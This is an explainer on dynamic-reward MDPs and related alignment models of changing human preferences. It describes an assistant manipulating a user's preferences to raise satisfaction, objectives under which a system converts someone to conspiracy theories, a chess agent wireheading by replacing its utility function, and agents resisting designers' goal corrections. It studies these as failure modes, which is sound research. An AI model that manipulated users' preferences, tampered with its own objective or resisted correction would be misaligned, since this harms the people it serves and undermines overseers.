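# Dynamic-reward MDPs and other formal models in which human reward can change

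## Decision processes and the assumption of a fixed human reward

A dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) is a mathematical model of an AI system that acts for a person whose preferences can change, sometimes because of what the system does. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* to study what it would mean for such a system to do what the person wants. Economists and computer scientists had already built related models, and others have followed. The AI models modify the older and simpler Markov decision process (MDP), in which an agent pursues a single fixed goal. Much of the work on teaching AI systems what people want is still based on the MDP.

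### The Markov decision process

An MDP describes an agent that acts repeatedly in a world its actions can change. It is a tuple ⟨S, A, T, R⟩, where S is the set of states the world can be in and A is the set of actions. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each such transition.

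The agent follows a policy, π, which is a rule for picking an action in each state, possibly at random. If a run lasts H steps (H is the horizon), the sum of its rewards is the return, and the agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return:

E[ Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], summed over t = 0, 1, …, H − 1

When a run has no natural end, modellers usually multiply rewards by a discount factor γ, just below 1, for each step of delay so that the sum stays finite. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of γ = 0.99, which makes a reward of 1 fifteen steps from now count for 0.86.

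"Markov" refers to the condition that, given the present state and action, nothing earlier affects what happens next. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their textbook, Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the modeller, who must include in the state everything from the past that affects the future.

The same chapter has an example with two states. A robot collects empty cans in an office, and its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low, it can also recharge. The textbook leaves the quantities as letters, so suppose that searching brings in 3 cans on average, waiting brings in 1, and each can is worth a reward of 1. Suppose that searching on a low battery drains the battery completely half the time. The robot then collects nothing, someone has to rescue it, which gives a reward of −3, and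 it begins the next step fully charged.

With one step left and a low battery, the robot should wait. Searching has an expected reward of ½ × 3 + ½ × (−3) = 0, recharging earns 0, and waiting earns 1. With two steps left, it should recharge and then search, which earns 0 + 3 = 3. Waiting twice earns 2, and searching first, then taking the best action for the resulting battery level, also earns 2 on average. The longer horizon makes it worth giving up one step's reward to reach a state where the robot can earn more.

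### Learning a reward from a person

Counting cans is easy, so a designer can write the reward function down. The textbook places this function outside the agent because it defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". This holds even if the agent knows exactly how its rewards arise.

Nobody can write R down in advance for an assistant that serves a person, so designers estimate it from what the person does or says, which is called reward learning. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm searches for the reward function that a person's observed behaviour best serves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common way of training chatbots, people compare pairs of outputs and an algorithm fits a reward function to their judgments. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) uses the usual setup, in which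 one ground-truth reward function generates all the comparisons.

Getting from choices to rewards takes a theory of how people choose, and the usual one is Boltzmann rationality. It is a model of noisy choice in which the probability of an option grows exponentially with its value to the person. For two options, A and B, it comes to

P(person chooses A) = exp(b·R(A)) / [exp(b·R(A)) + exp(b·R(B))]

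where b measures how consistent the person is. At b = 0 they toss a coin, and at a very high b they almost always take the better option. Only the gap between the two rewards matters. With b = 1, someone for whom A is worth 1 more than B picks A 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 raises that to 95%. Learning runs the formula backwards, from the recorded choices to the reward function that makes them most probable.

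The formula is convenient but often wrong. Carroll and colleagues point out that a learner that uses it may infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose, or that people who click on clickbait want more of it. A change in behaviour also does not always come from a change in reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a person who is still finding out which actions give high reward. Their choices change as they improve, but their reward function stays the same.

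The basic arrangement has changed little. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent's reward at each step is the environment's reward plus a weighted prediction of the human's reward. The states are the agent's, and the tuple has no separate element for the person's condition.

### When the agent cannot see everything

In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, part of the state is hidden. The agent receives observations that depend on the true state, and it keeps a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the possible true states, given its past observations and actions. It updates this distribution with Bayes' rule after each observation. An agent that knows how its world works needs only the belief state to act optimally, though Murphy calls the computation "wildly intractable" in general, and practical systems approximate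 it.

The hidden part can be what the person wants. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), for instance, a robot helps someone build a shape out of blocks without knowing which shape they want. The robot revises its belief after every block the person places, but the person has known the shape from the start. The assistant's belief about a preference can therefore change at every step even though the preference is fixed in the model. Readers can easily mistake a model of the assistant's uncertainty for a model of human change.

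### Alice's two requests

Carroll and colleagues begin with an informal example. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food.

An MDP in which R stands for what Alice wants makes two assumptions about her, and the first is that she has one reward function. One function can still return different numbers in different states. For example, breakfast is worth a lot to Alice before she has eaten and very little afterward, and R can represent this if the state records whether she has eaten. Her two requests are harder to represent because they concern the same event. Looking ahead to the evening of the fast food order, Alice judged that refusing it would be best, but during that evening she judges that refusing would be worst. R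 can assign only one number to refusing the order that evening.

Fitting a single reward function to Alice's behaviour when her reward has changed gives a plausible but wrong answer. Suppose she chooses between a salad and a burger on a hundred evenings, and takes the salad 48 times in the first fifty and 25 times in the last fifty. She takes the salad 73 times in total, so the Boltzmann formula with b = 1 gives a reward gap of about 1, a mild and steady preference for salad. Alice never had that preference. The same formula gives a gap of about 3.2 for the first fifty evenings and zero for the last fifty.

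A defender of the fixed reward can answer that Alice has wanted the same thing throughout (her health, say, with some allowance for pleasure) and that a better theory of temptation would recover it from her choices. That may be right, though Carroll and colleagues doubt that such a "true reward function" exists for everyone. Their main reply is the practical one that any technique now available is likely to return different functions if designers run it on the same person at times far enough apart, and designers have to work with those functions. This seems true of current techniques, whether or not Alice has a fixed reward.

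The second assumption, which the textbook rule requires, is that the assistant cannot change Alice's reward function. Carroll and colleagues continue their example with an assistant trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, it learns that soothing her worries about her health produces more satisfaction than continually encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her and supports her fast food habit, and she ends up content.

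The robot with the low battery gave up a step's reward to reach a state where rewards were easier to earn, and this was good planning. If Alice's ratings supply the reward, and the assistant's actions can shift her standards, then lowering her standards is good planning in the same sense. An optimiser that works from the tuple ⟨S, A, T, R⟩ cannot tell the two apart, because the tuple does not distinguish a change in Alice's circumstances from a change in the standard by which she judges them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the more general point that when a system estimates a person's well-being and tries to raise it, its actions can shape the person's later preferences and beliefs, and unconstrained optimisation takes no account of this.

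### Earlier models

Economists encountered this problem first. Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, describes standard economic theory as treating individual preferences as fixed and determined outside the model. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker dropped this assumption in *Notes on endogenous change of tastes* (1971), where tastes depend on past consumption. Economists judge an economy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, and in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005) he asked how they can do so with "a measuring rod that itself changes with the system".

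Von Weizsäcker's answer was that it depends on how tastes change. Tastes are adaptive if people come to value what they have more highly than they would have from some other position. Someone with adaptive tastes resists change, so a series of changes that each look like an improvement at the time cannot lead them back to where they began. Someone with the opposite tastes always comes to value more highly whatever they have just given up, so a series of changes could return them to the start with nothing gained, even though they saw each one as an improvement. In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014), he sharpened this claim to say that, when past consumption shapes preferences, those preferences are adaptive if and only if no series of improvements leads back to its starting point.

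Computer scientists, by contrast, started with fixed preferences that the machine cannot observe. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) defined the hidden-goal MDP, developing an idea from their 2007 paper of the same title. A user picks a goal at the start of an episode, such as the folder in which to save a file, and the assistant observes the user's clicks and offers shortcuts. The goal stays constant until the episode ends, which is a safe assumption for a task like finding a folder.

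*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea of a hidden goal to the general problem of giving machines the right objective. It modelled this problem as an assistance game, in which a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person knows. The paper defines the unknown part, θ, as a set of "static reward parameters", which are drawn once, before the first move. Later work has mostly enlarged the set of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, but the goal is still fixed when the episode begins. The DR-MDP, introduced in 2024, lets θ change during the episode.

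### Fixed, drifting and influenced preferences

Let θ now stand for the preference state, which is everything about the person at a given time that affects how they evaluate outcomes. A model that tracks both θ and the state of the world needs a transition function for the pair, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), and the form of this function matters a great deal.

If the preference state is fixed, the world moves and θ does not:

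T = P(s′ | s, θ, a) if θ′ = θ, and 0 otherwise

Hidden-goal MDPs and assistance games in their original form belong here. If the preference state drifts, it changes by a law of its own, D, in which the agent's action has no part:

T = P(s′ | s, θ, a) × D(θ′ | θ)

Ageing is the obvious example, and one that von Weizsäcker's model leaves out, since tastes there respond only to what a person has consumed. If the agent influences the preference state, its action enters the law:

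T = P(s′ | s, θ, a) × G(θ′ | s, θ, a, s′)

*NOPA* (2023) models a household helper that has to guess a person's goal. Its goal-transition function has exactly this form, and the helper's own action is one of the inputs. The notation allows the helper's action to influence the goal but doesn't require it, because a function's output need not depend on every input.

It is easier to make the reverse mistake of treating a preference change as drift when the agent can influence it. Suppose the law for θ depends on the state s but not directly on the action a, and s includes what is in Alice's kitchen. If the assistant does the shopping, it influences her tastes by changing what food she has at home. A preference state drifts, in the strict sense, only when its law depends on nothing that the agent can affect.

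An example with invented numbers shows how much the three cases can differ. Suppose Alice starts out wanting to eat well and, once she stops wanting to, never starts again. If her preference state is fixed, she will certainly still want to eat well after ten weeks. If it drifts, with a 10% chance of lapsing each week whatever the assistant does, the probability falls to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the assistant soothes her worries and this raises the weekly chance to 30%, the probability falls to 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. This last case combines drift and influence, since ten of the thirty percentage points would be there without any soothing and the assistant adds the other twenty. Someone who saw only the weeks in which the assistant soothed her would see a lapse rate of 30% and could not tell how much of it the assistant caused.

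## The dynamic-reward MDP and its preference state

A transition function for θ describes how Alice's preferences change, but not what she wants at each value of θ. The DR-MDP specifies both. Carroll and colleagues define it as a tuple ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩. S and A are the world states and actions of an ordinary MDP, Θ is the set of preference states the person can be in, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the joint transition function, and R_θ(s, a, s′) is a family of reward functions, one for each θ in Θ.

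The DR-MDP adds a subscript to R, which marks the preference state used to evaluate a step. This need not be the state the person is in when the step happens. Suppose that for five weeks Alice wants to eat well, and for the next five she doesn't. An MDP with one step per week assigns ten rewards to that run. The DR-MDP assigns twenty, because it evaluates every week under both of her preference states. This includes evaluating the burgers she eats in week eight under her earlier, health-conscious preferences, and the salads she eats in week two under her later ones.

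An ordinary MDP can include θ in its state, so that a single function R(s, θ, a, s′, θ′) returns different numbers depending on Alice's condition, but that function gives only one number per step. Carroll and colleagues point out that the designer still has to choose that number, and that using Alice's evaluation at the time makes her present self the judge of each moment. Suppose someone has manipulated Alice and she is happy with the result. Before the manipulation she would have condemned it. The DR-MDP can represent her earlier judgment of her later happiness, which seems relevant to whether the system treated her well.

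### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's first formal example has one world state, two preference states and two actions. At each step, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step, which the paper calls "influenced". If it does nothing, he is "natural" at the next step, whatever he was before. He starts out natural. The two Bobs evaluate the actions as follows:

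| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Each row applies to every step, including steps that Bob spends in the other condition. Natural Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them, while influenced Bob wants it always to show them, even if he stops believing them. In a two-step run where the system shows the theories and then does nothing, Bob is natural at the first step and influenced at the second. The run is worth −100 + 10 = −90 by natural Bob's standard and 100 − 100 = 0 by influenced Bob's.

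Carroll and colleagues invented the numbers, which they defend as plausible answers Bob would give if asked, in each condition, to value each action. Someone who thinks badly of conspiracy theorists might well say that he doesn't want conspiracy material, especially if he became a conspiracy theorist himself.

A critic might answer that natural Bob's −100 is too small. If he minds becoming a conspiracy theorist, his objection should grow with the length of the run, so that many steps of later enjoyment cannot outweigh it. The paper replies that this would turn the rewards into strategic votes. Natural Bob would choose his number to outweigh influenced Bob's, influenced Bob could then raise his own, and they would never settle on final numbers. The numbers make sense only as reports of how much each Bob cares, and nobody has a way to guarantee that people will report sincerely.

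### Normative ambiguity

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected total reward when that one preference state judges every step:

E[ Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], summed over t = 0, 1, …, H − 1

The person's actual preference state can change many times during the run, while the θ in this formula stays fixed. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal under every θ in Θ.

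The conspiracy example meets this definition at any horizon. Suppose a run has H steps and the system does nothing in k of them. The totals are

Natural Bob: 10k − 100(H − k) = 110k − 100H

Influenced Bob: −100k + 100(H − k) = 100H − 200k

Natural Bob's total rises with k and influenced Bob's falls, so the only optimal policy for natural Bob is to do nothing at every step, and the only one for influenced Bob is to show conspiracy theories at every step. A randomized policy does no better, because its expected totals depend on the average value of k in the same way. Over ten steps, doing nothing throughout is worth 100 to natural Bob and −1,000 to influenced Bob, while showing the theories throughout is worth −1,000 to natural Bob and 1,000 to influenced Bob.

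This argument doesn't depend on comparing the size of one Bob's rewards with the other's. If influenced Bob's rewards were a thousand times larger or smaller, each Bob's best policy would be the same, and so would the ambiguity. This is useful because it is doubtful that anyone can measure the rewards of two versions of a person on a common scale. The sizes do matter when an objective adds up rewards from different preference states, as some trajectory objectives do.

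Preference states can also assign different rewards without causing ambiguity. If influenced Bob valued doing nothing at 1 and the theories at −5, he would differ from natural Bob on both numbers, but the two would still want the system to do nothing. When the same policy is best under every preference state, Carroll and colleagues take it to be the natural choice for the whole problem. Every ordinary MDP is unambiguous because it has only one θ.

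The definition is strict, however, and does not measure how much is at stake. Two preference states that differ only on the wording of a morning greeting make a DR-MDP ambiguous, just as the two Bobs do. Any realistic model of a person, with many preference states and actions, will probably be ambiguous somewhere. Whether the ambiguity is serious depends on the rewards themselves.

### What the preference state contains

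Carroll and colleagues call θ the cognitive state because it includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. It is this broad because they define a person's reward function under θ as whatever the best available reward-learning method would output if someone used it now to learn how that person would evaluate every possible step.

Existing methods can wrongly treat clicks on clickbait as a wish to see more of it, and they also treat passing temptations as preferences. If someone resolves not to eat a donut and then eats it, a learner may infer that they prefer eating it. The learned reward can then change when a person gets hungry, cheers up or forms a false belief, even if they value the same things as before. θ should therefore include hunger, mood and beliefs.

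Under this definition, what counts as preference change depends on the method. If a better method could detect hunger and remove its effect, hunger would no longer change the reward, and modellers could take it out of θ. Carroll and colleagues accept this. They think hunger and changes of belief should generally not count as changes in reward, but they leave the model neutral on the question, partly because separating beliefs from values itself requires value judgments.

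Noise is a harder problem for the definition. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies whether people like chatbot answers that draw on personal information, had ten people compare pairs of responses and repeat the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. A method that learned a reward from the first day's answers alone could easily learn a different one from the second day's. Yet someone whose preferences never changed, and who picked the response they liked better 80% of the time, would also pick the same response both times in 68% of comparisons (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Read literally, the definition would give this person two reward functions. A modeller can reduce the noise by collecting more answers, but that takes time, and the person's preferences may really change in the meantime.

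Some ratings may not reflect any preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked at 44 cases in which a person rated the same chatbot exchange more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of these cases and formed one on the spot in 14. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. The DR-MDP could represent this with three preference states, but it would be odd to say that the person's standards for greetings had changed twice.

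Designers also can't rely on such errors to cancel out. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. A designer who builds a DR-MDP from data like these could mistake carelessness for more permissive values.

### The objection that there is one true reward function

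These difficulties strengthen the objection that Alice has always had one true reward function. If the apparent changes come from poor measurement, a designer should improve the measurements rather than build a model with many reward functions.

If a reward can depend on the whole history of a run, including every preference state along the way, then in principle a single reward function can represent any overall judgment of what the system should do. But someone has to reach that judgment first, which in Bob's case means deciding between natural Bob and influenced Bob. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a correct judgment always exists, but they suppose for the sake of argument that it does. They consider two ways a designer could try to find it, and expect both to fail.

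One way is to correct the person's inconsistent and biased feedback. This needs a good model of how people go wrong, and the usual model, Boltzmann rationality, is not good enough. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue that treating people as noisily rational and their feedback as unbiased is too simple, and that models of people need to be personal, contextual and dynamic.

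Armstrong and Mindermann proved that observation alone cannot reveal both what someone prefers and how rational they are, unless the observer makes normative assumptions, as Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) explain in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. This is a problem for learning a person's errors from the same data as their reward. In the Boltzmann formula, for example, reversing the signs of b and every reward leaves the product b·R, and therefore the probability of every choice, unchanged. Someone who keeps ordering burgers may like burgers and choose well, or may dislike them and tend to choose what they dislike. The second reading is absurd but fits the orders equally well, so the observer has to rule it out by assuming that people mostly choose what they like. Less absurd cases, like the donut, need assumptions that people dispute.

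The other way is to put the person in a condition where their feedback needs no correction. Carroll and colleagues cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to go by what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, who is omniscient. Nobody can put Alice in either condition before she rates her dinner. Franklin and colleagues add that the choice of ideal conditions is itself a matter of preference. Many accounts favour calm reflection and full information, but some people may feel that the more emotional parts of their lives reveal their true preferences.

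Carroll and colleagues therefore repeat that, in practice, designers have to work with the reward functions they can learn. They accept that better approximations might one day make the gap between the learned reward functions and the true one unimportant, but they know of no promising method that would scale.

This is a good reason to study several learned reward functions at once, but it does not show that they all deserve the same weight. If Alice has a true reward function, some of her preference states are closer to it than others. The definition of normative ambiguity leaves out these differences because it counts every θ equally. A designer can still favour one preference state, but the reasons for doing so have to come from outside the model.

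### Reachable preference states

Because every θ counts equally, it matters which ones are in Θ. Carroll and colleagues include only reachable preference states. A state is reachable if, under at least one policy, the person has a nonzero probability of being in it at some time. Bob's natural and influenced states are both reachable, since he starts in the first and enters the second as soon as the system shows him conspiracy theories.

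The policy that reaches a preference state can be one that nobody would ever use. A system that always does nothing never produces influenced Bob, but his verdict still makes the problem ambiguous. If the system could not convert Bob, Θ would contain only natural Bob, and doing nothing would be unambiguously optimal. Giving a system the power to persuade can therefore make a clear problem ambiguous even if the system never uses that power. This seems right as a description of the designer's problem, because a designer who trains such a system has to decide whether influenced Bob's approval counts. It is much less plausible that influenced Bob's approval should count merely because the system could create him.

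The restriction also excludes preference states that a person may care about a great deal. Alice might want the system to follow the judgment of a wiser and better informed version of herself that no policy can produce. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that people aspire to states they cannot reach, but leave them out for simplicity. Including them would require deciding which imaginary selves to include. It could also make an unambiguous problem ambiguous, but never the reverse, because a policy would have to be optimal for the new selves as well as the old ones.

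### Preferences about changing preferences

Strictly, Natural Bob's −100 is a penalty for what the system shows him, not for becoming a conspiracy theorist. The inputs to R_θ(s, a, s′) are the world state, the action and the next world state, not the preference state Bob is in or the one he moves to.

This makes little difference in the original example, where showing Bob the theories always leaves him influenced. But suppose the theories convince him only half the time, and natural Bob finds them harmless when they don't. The world state and the action are the same whether or not he is convinced, so natural Bob's reward function has to return the same number in both cases. A modeller could give the action an average penalty, half of what natural Bob would assign to being convinced. But that penalty is wrong if Bob already believes the theories, and natural Bob's reward function has no input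 that distinguishes this situation. The modeller would have to add a record of Bob's beliefs to the world state, which makes the distinction between s and θ less clear.

Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation that a DR-MDP can express a preference about influence only implicitly, by making influence part of an optimal policy under some reward function. They suggest letting reward functions evaluate the transition from one reward function to another. The single function R(s, θ, a, s′, θ′) takes θ and θ′ as inputs, so it can evaluate this transition, but only by one standard. A DR-MDP has a separate reward function for each preference state, but these functions lack those inputs. Combining the two features would require a function Rⱼ(s, θ, a, s′, θ′) for each preference state j from which transitions are evaluated.

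Franklin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of preference that such a model might represent. Meta-preferences are about which preferences to have, such as a wish to be free of one's own racist instincts. Preference-change preferences are about how one comes to have them. For example, someone may be glad to learn to like opera by listening to it but object to acquiring the same taste through subliminal messages. The DR-MDP can capture part of this objection because its reward depends on the action, so sending a subliminal message can receive a low reward. But it cannot give the low reward only to messages that succeed in changing the person's preferences.

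*Constructive Alignment* instead restricts the policies that a system may follow. It tracks the person's beliefs separately from θ and sets limits, which it calls meta-preferences, on how a policy may change the person. One of them caps the distance, at each step, between the person's average preference state under the policy and under a baseline policy. Because the cap applies to an average, it can allow large but rare changes. If natural Bob counts as 0, influenced Bob as 1, and the baseline is to do nothing, a cap of 0.1 allows a system to show Bob conspiracy theories on a random tenth of the steps, even if they convert him every time. A second limit, on the total over the run, would restrict how long this could go on. The designer has to set both limits, and they cannot vary with θ in this formalism, although natural Bob and influenced Bob could disagree about where to set them.

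## Which preference state judges each step

In a DR-MDP, natural Bob and influenced Bob both evaluate every step of a run. A designer who wants one best policy has to combine their evaluations or choose between them. Carroll and colleagues represent this decision as a trajectory objective, U. A trajectory ξ consists of the world state, preference state and action at every step of a run. U(ξ) is a single score for the trajectory, and a policy is optimal with respect to U if no other policy has a higher expected score.

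### Eight objectives

U could be any function of the record, but most of the paper's objectives add up the rewards of the steps. They differ in which preference state's reward function they use at each step. In the table, rₜ(θ) is short for R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), the reward for step t under preference state θ, and E[Σ …] is an expected sum over all the steps of a run.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Which preference state judges |
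|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | E[Σ rₜ(θₜ)] | The state the person is in at each step judges that step. |
| Final reward | E[Σ rₜ(θ_H)] | The state the person ends up in judges the whole run. |
| Initial reward | E[Σ rₜ(θ₀)] | The state the person starts in judges the whole run. |
| Natural shifts reward | E[Σ Σ_θ pₜ(θ) · rₜ(θ)] | Each state θ judges step t with weight pₜ(θ), the probability that the person would be in θ by then if the system did nothing. |
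| Constrained real-time reward | E[Σ rₜ(θₜ)], using only policies that leave the evolution of θ as it would be if the system did nothing | The state the person is in judges each step, and the system may not influence it. |
| Myopic reward | E[rₜ(θₜ)], for one step at a time | The state the person is in judges the present step, and the system ignores all later ones. |
| Privileged reward | E[Σ rₜ(θ*)] | One state, θ*, which the designer considers the correct one, judges the whole run. |
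| ParetoUD | No single sum; E[Σ rₜ(θ)] must be at least as high as if the system did nothing, for every θ | Every reachable state judges the whole run and can veto a policy. |

Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods come close to one or another of these objectives, although engineers rarely pick an objective from such a list. A recommender system that learns by reinforcement usually counts clicks as they happen, which resembles real-time reward. Learning a reward function from a person and then optimising it over long simulated conversations resembles initial reward. RLHF for chatbots resembles final reward if each word or word fragment counts as a step, because raters judge an answer after reading all of it. If each answer counts as a step, it resembles myopic reward. These comparisons assume idealised conditions, such as a system that can work out the person's preference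 state from what it observes.

### Five steps with Bob

Suppose Bob starts out natural and the run has five steps. If the system never shows him conspiracy theories, he stays natural, and the run is worth 5 × 10 = 50 under real-time, initial and final reward alike. If it always shows them, he is natural at the first step and influenced from then on. The totals are

Real-time reward: −100 + 4 × 100 = 300

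Initial reward: 5 × (−100) = −500

Final reward: 5 × 100 = 500

Influence therefore scores higher than inaction under real-time and final reward, but much lower under initial reward. The events and each Bob's opinion of them are the same in all three sums, which differ only in whose opinion counts at each step.

Under real-time reward, the best policy depends on the length of the run. Over H steps, always showing the theories earns −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200, and never showing them earns 10H. With two steps, the totals are 0 and 20, so the system should do nothing. With three, they are 100 and 30, so it should show the theories, and every further step widens the gap by 90. Mixed policies do no better, because each step of delay before converting Bob replaces a reward of 100 with one of 10, and any pause after converting him replaces a reward of 100 with one of −100.

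Natural Bob would give −100 to every one of these steps, but real-time reward includes that −100 only for the first step. Bob is influenced after that, so real-time reward no longer uses his natural preferences.

Someone committed to real-time reward can accept this result because, if the numbers are right, Bob has one bad step and then many good ones. Carroll and colleagues reply that this requires two assumptions that philosophers and economists dispute. The first is that a person's well-being is a sum over separate times, which nearly all the objectives in the table also assume. The second is that rewards from different preference states are on a common scale.

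The best policies under real-time and final reward depend on the second assumption. If we divide influenced Bob's rewards by 100, he values the theories at 1 and doing nothing at −1, and both Bobs still want the same policies as before. But always showing the theories is now worth −96 in real-time reward and 5 in final reward, so doing nothing, at 50, becomes the best policy under both. The best policy under initial reward is the same on either scale, because initial reward uses only one Bob's numbers. Objectives that compare the two Bobs' rewards depend on a scale that nobody knows how to set, which is a serious weakness.

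Real-time reward can favor influencing a person even when the original and influenced selves both prefer inaction and their rewards are on a common scale. In another example from the paper, a person initially values inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Once influenced, they value inaction at 25 and influence at 20, so both selves prefer inaction by 5 at every step. Over five steps, inaction earns 25 in real-time reward, but influencing the person four times and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 85. The original self would value that run at 5 and inaction at 25, while the influenced self would value them at 105 and 125.

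Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect the judgment on which both selves agree. The rewards are whatever a reward-learning method outputs, so someone who prefers the higher total is not necessarily choosing the happier outcome. A person who had only become a more generous rater would produce the same numbers.

### Later and earlier judges

The argument for final reward is that people often understand an experience better once it is over. This is a good reason when they have learned something, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that values can also change through drift, choice or transformation, and that the later preferences are then no more informed or rational than the earlier ones. In Bob's case, final reward makes influence optimal even in a run of one step, because showing him the theories turns him into the influenced Bob, who values that step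 at 100, while doing nothing gets a reward of 10.

Using the initial reward prevents the system from changing the preferences by which it is judged. This protects Bob if he starts out natural, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to show him the theories at every step. If he lost interest by chance, the system would convert him back. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises a similar worry that assistants may anchor people to their present values by keeping them from experiences that would change those values. In the paper's model, stronger anchoring to historical preferences lowers the population's utility, though an AI that updates its picture of users quickly can offset part of the loss.

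A system that maximizes initial reward may still change the person's initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He won't pursue poetry unless his assistant motivates him, and once he is a poet he will dislike it. Under initial reward, the assistant should make him a poet and keep him one, although this changes his preferences and leaves him unhappy at every later step. Natural shifts reward leads to the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition if the assistant had done nothing.

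Another option is to give every self some weight. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that a rational person should choose using a weighted combination of the values of their past, present and expected future selves. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* notes that a system that learns only from historical preferences gives future selves no weight. If natural Bob has weight w and influenced Bob has 1 − w, each step of doing nothing is worth 110w − 100 and each step of conspiracy theories is worth 100 − 200w. The system should do nothing if w is above about 0.65.

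That threshold again depends on a common scale, and the designer still has to choose w. Carroll and colleagues consider Pettigrew's theory a significant advance but find it unclear how to set the weights over a series of decisions. They also suspect that natural Bob's rewards already reflect how much he cares about being a happy conspiracy theorist later, in which case the weights would count that concern twice.

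### An agent that can change its own goals

An earlier model posed the choice between present and future judges for an agent whose own goals can change. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied an agent that chooses two things at every step: an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. A utility function here gives each history a number between 0 and 1. They compared three ways in which such an agent could value its future from time t:

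- A hedonistic agent maximises the expected value of Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₖ₊₁, so it judges each later step k by the utility function it will have just after that step.
- A realistic agent maximises the expected value of Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ, so its present utility function judges everything. It also predicts correctly that its future self will act on whatever utility function it has by then.
- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function too, but it predicts the future as if its present policy would choose every later action.

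Their example is a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. With γ = 0.99, a utility of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, the most that any future can be worth. A hedonistic agent therefore does best to make the replacement, whatever happens on the board. A realistic agent declines because its future self would stop trying to win, which would yield less utility under its present utility function. An ignorant agent is indifferent and may make the change by accident.

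In 2016, Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by the original utility function, at least in the situations it actually reaches. Hibbard had shown in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent that judges by its present utility function will not modify that function, provided it modifies itself only when this brings a strict gain. The 2016 theorem does not require that condition.

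It does need the agent to optimise perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, considered an agent whose choices can fall short of the best by up to ε. After t steps in which it could modify itself, its worst-case loss is

min( ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ) )

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this loss is 0.01 at the first step and about 1.7 at step 50. By step 67 it reaches 10, which is everything the agent could have earned. The loss grows because discounting makes a large loss far in the future count as only a small error now. If an agent optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, its worst-case loss stays at 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 with the same numbers, however long it runs.

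Hedonistic agents resemble systems that maximise real-time reward, and realistic agents resemble systems that maximise initial reward. The case for keeping the original goal is weaker for people, because Bob may have good reasons to change his mind, whereas the chess agent's designer chose its goal and has a reason to preserve it. Everitt and colleagues list drawbacks even for machines: a realistic agent resists designers who try to correct a badly specified goal, and it may turn itself into an agent that no longer learns what its goal should be.

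The theorem also does not imply that Derek's assistant will preserve his preferences. A realistic chess agent preserves its goal because its future self will act on that goal. Derek's assistant keeps pursuing the same objective however his preferences change, so it has no such reason to preserve them unless Derek's own actions affect the outcome.

### The Pareto criterion

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to avoid having to choose one preference state by which to judge policies. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy is unambiguously desirable if, under each reachable preference state, its expected total reward is at least as high as that of inaction. Inaction always passes this test because it ties with itself. The Pareto part then rejects any passing policy if another passing policy is better under at least one preference state and worse under none.

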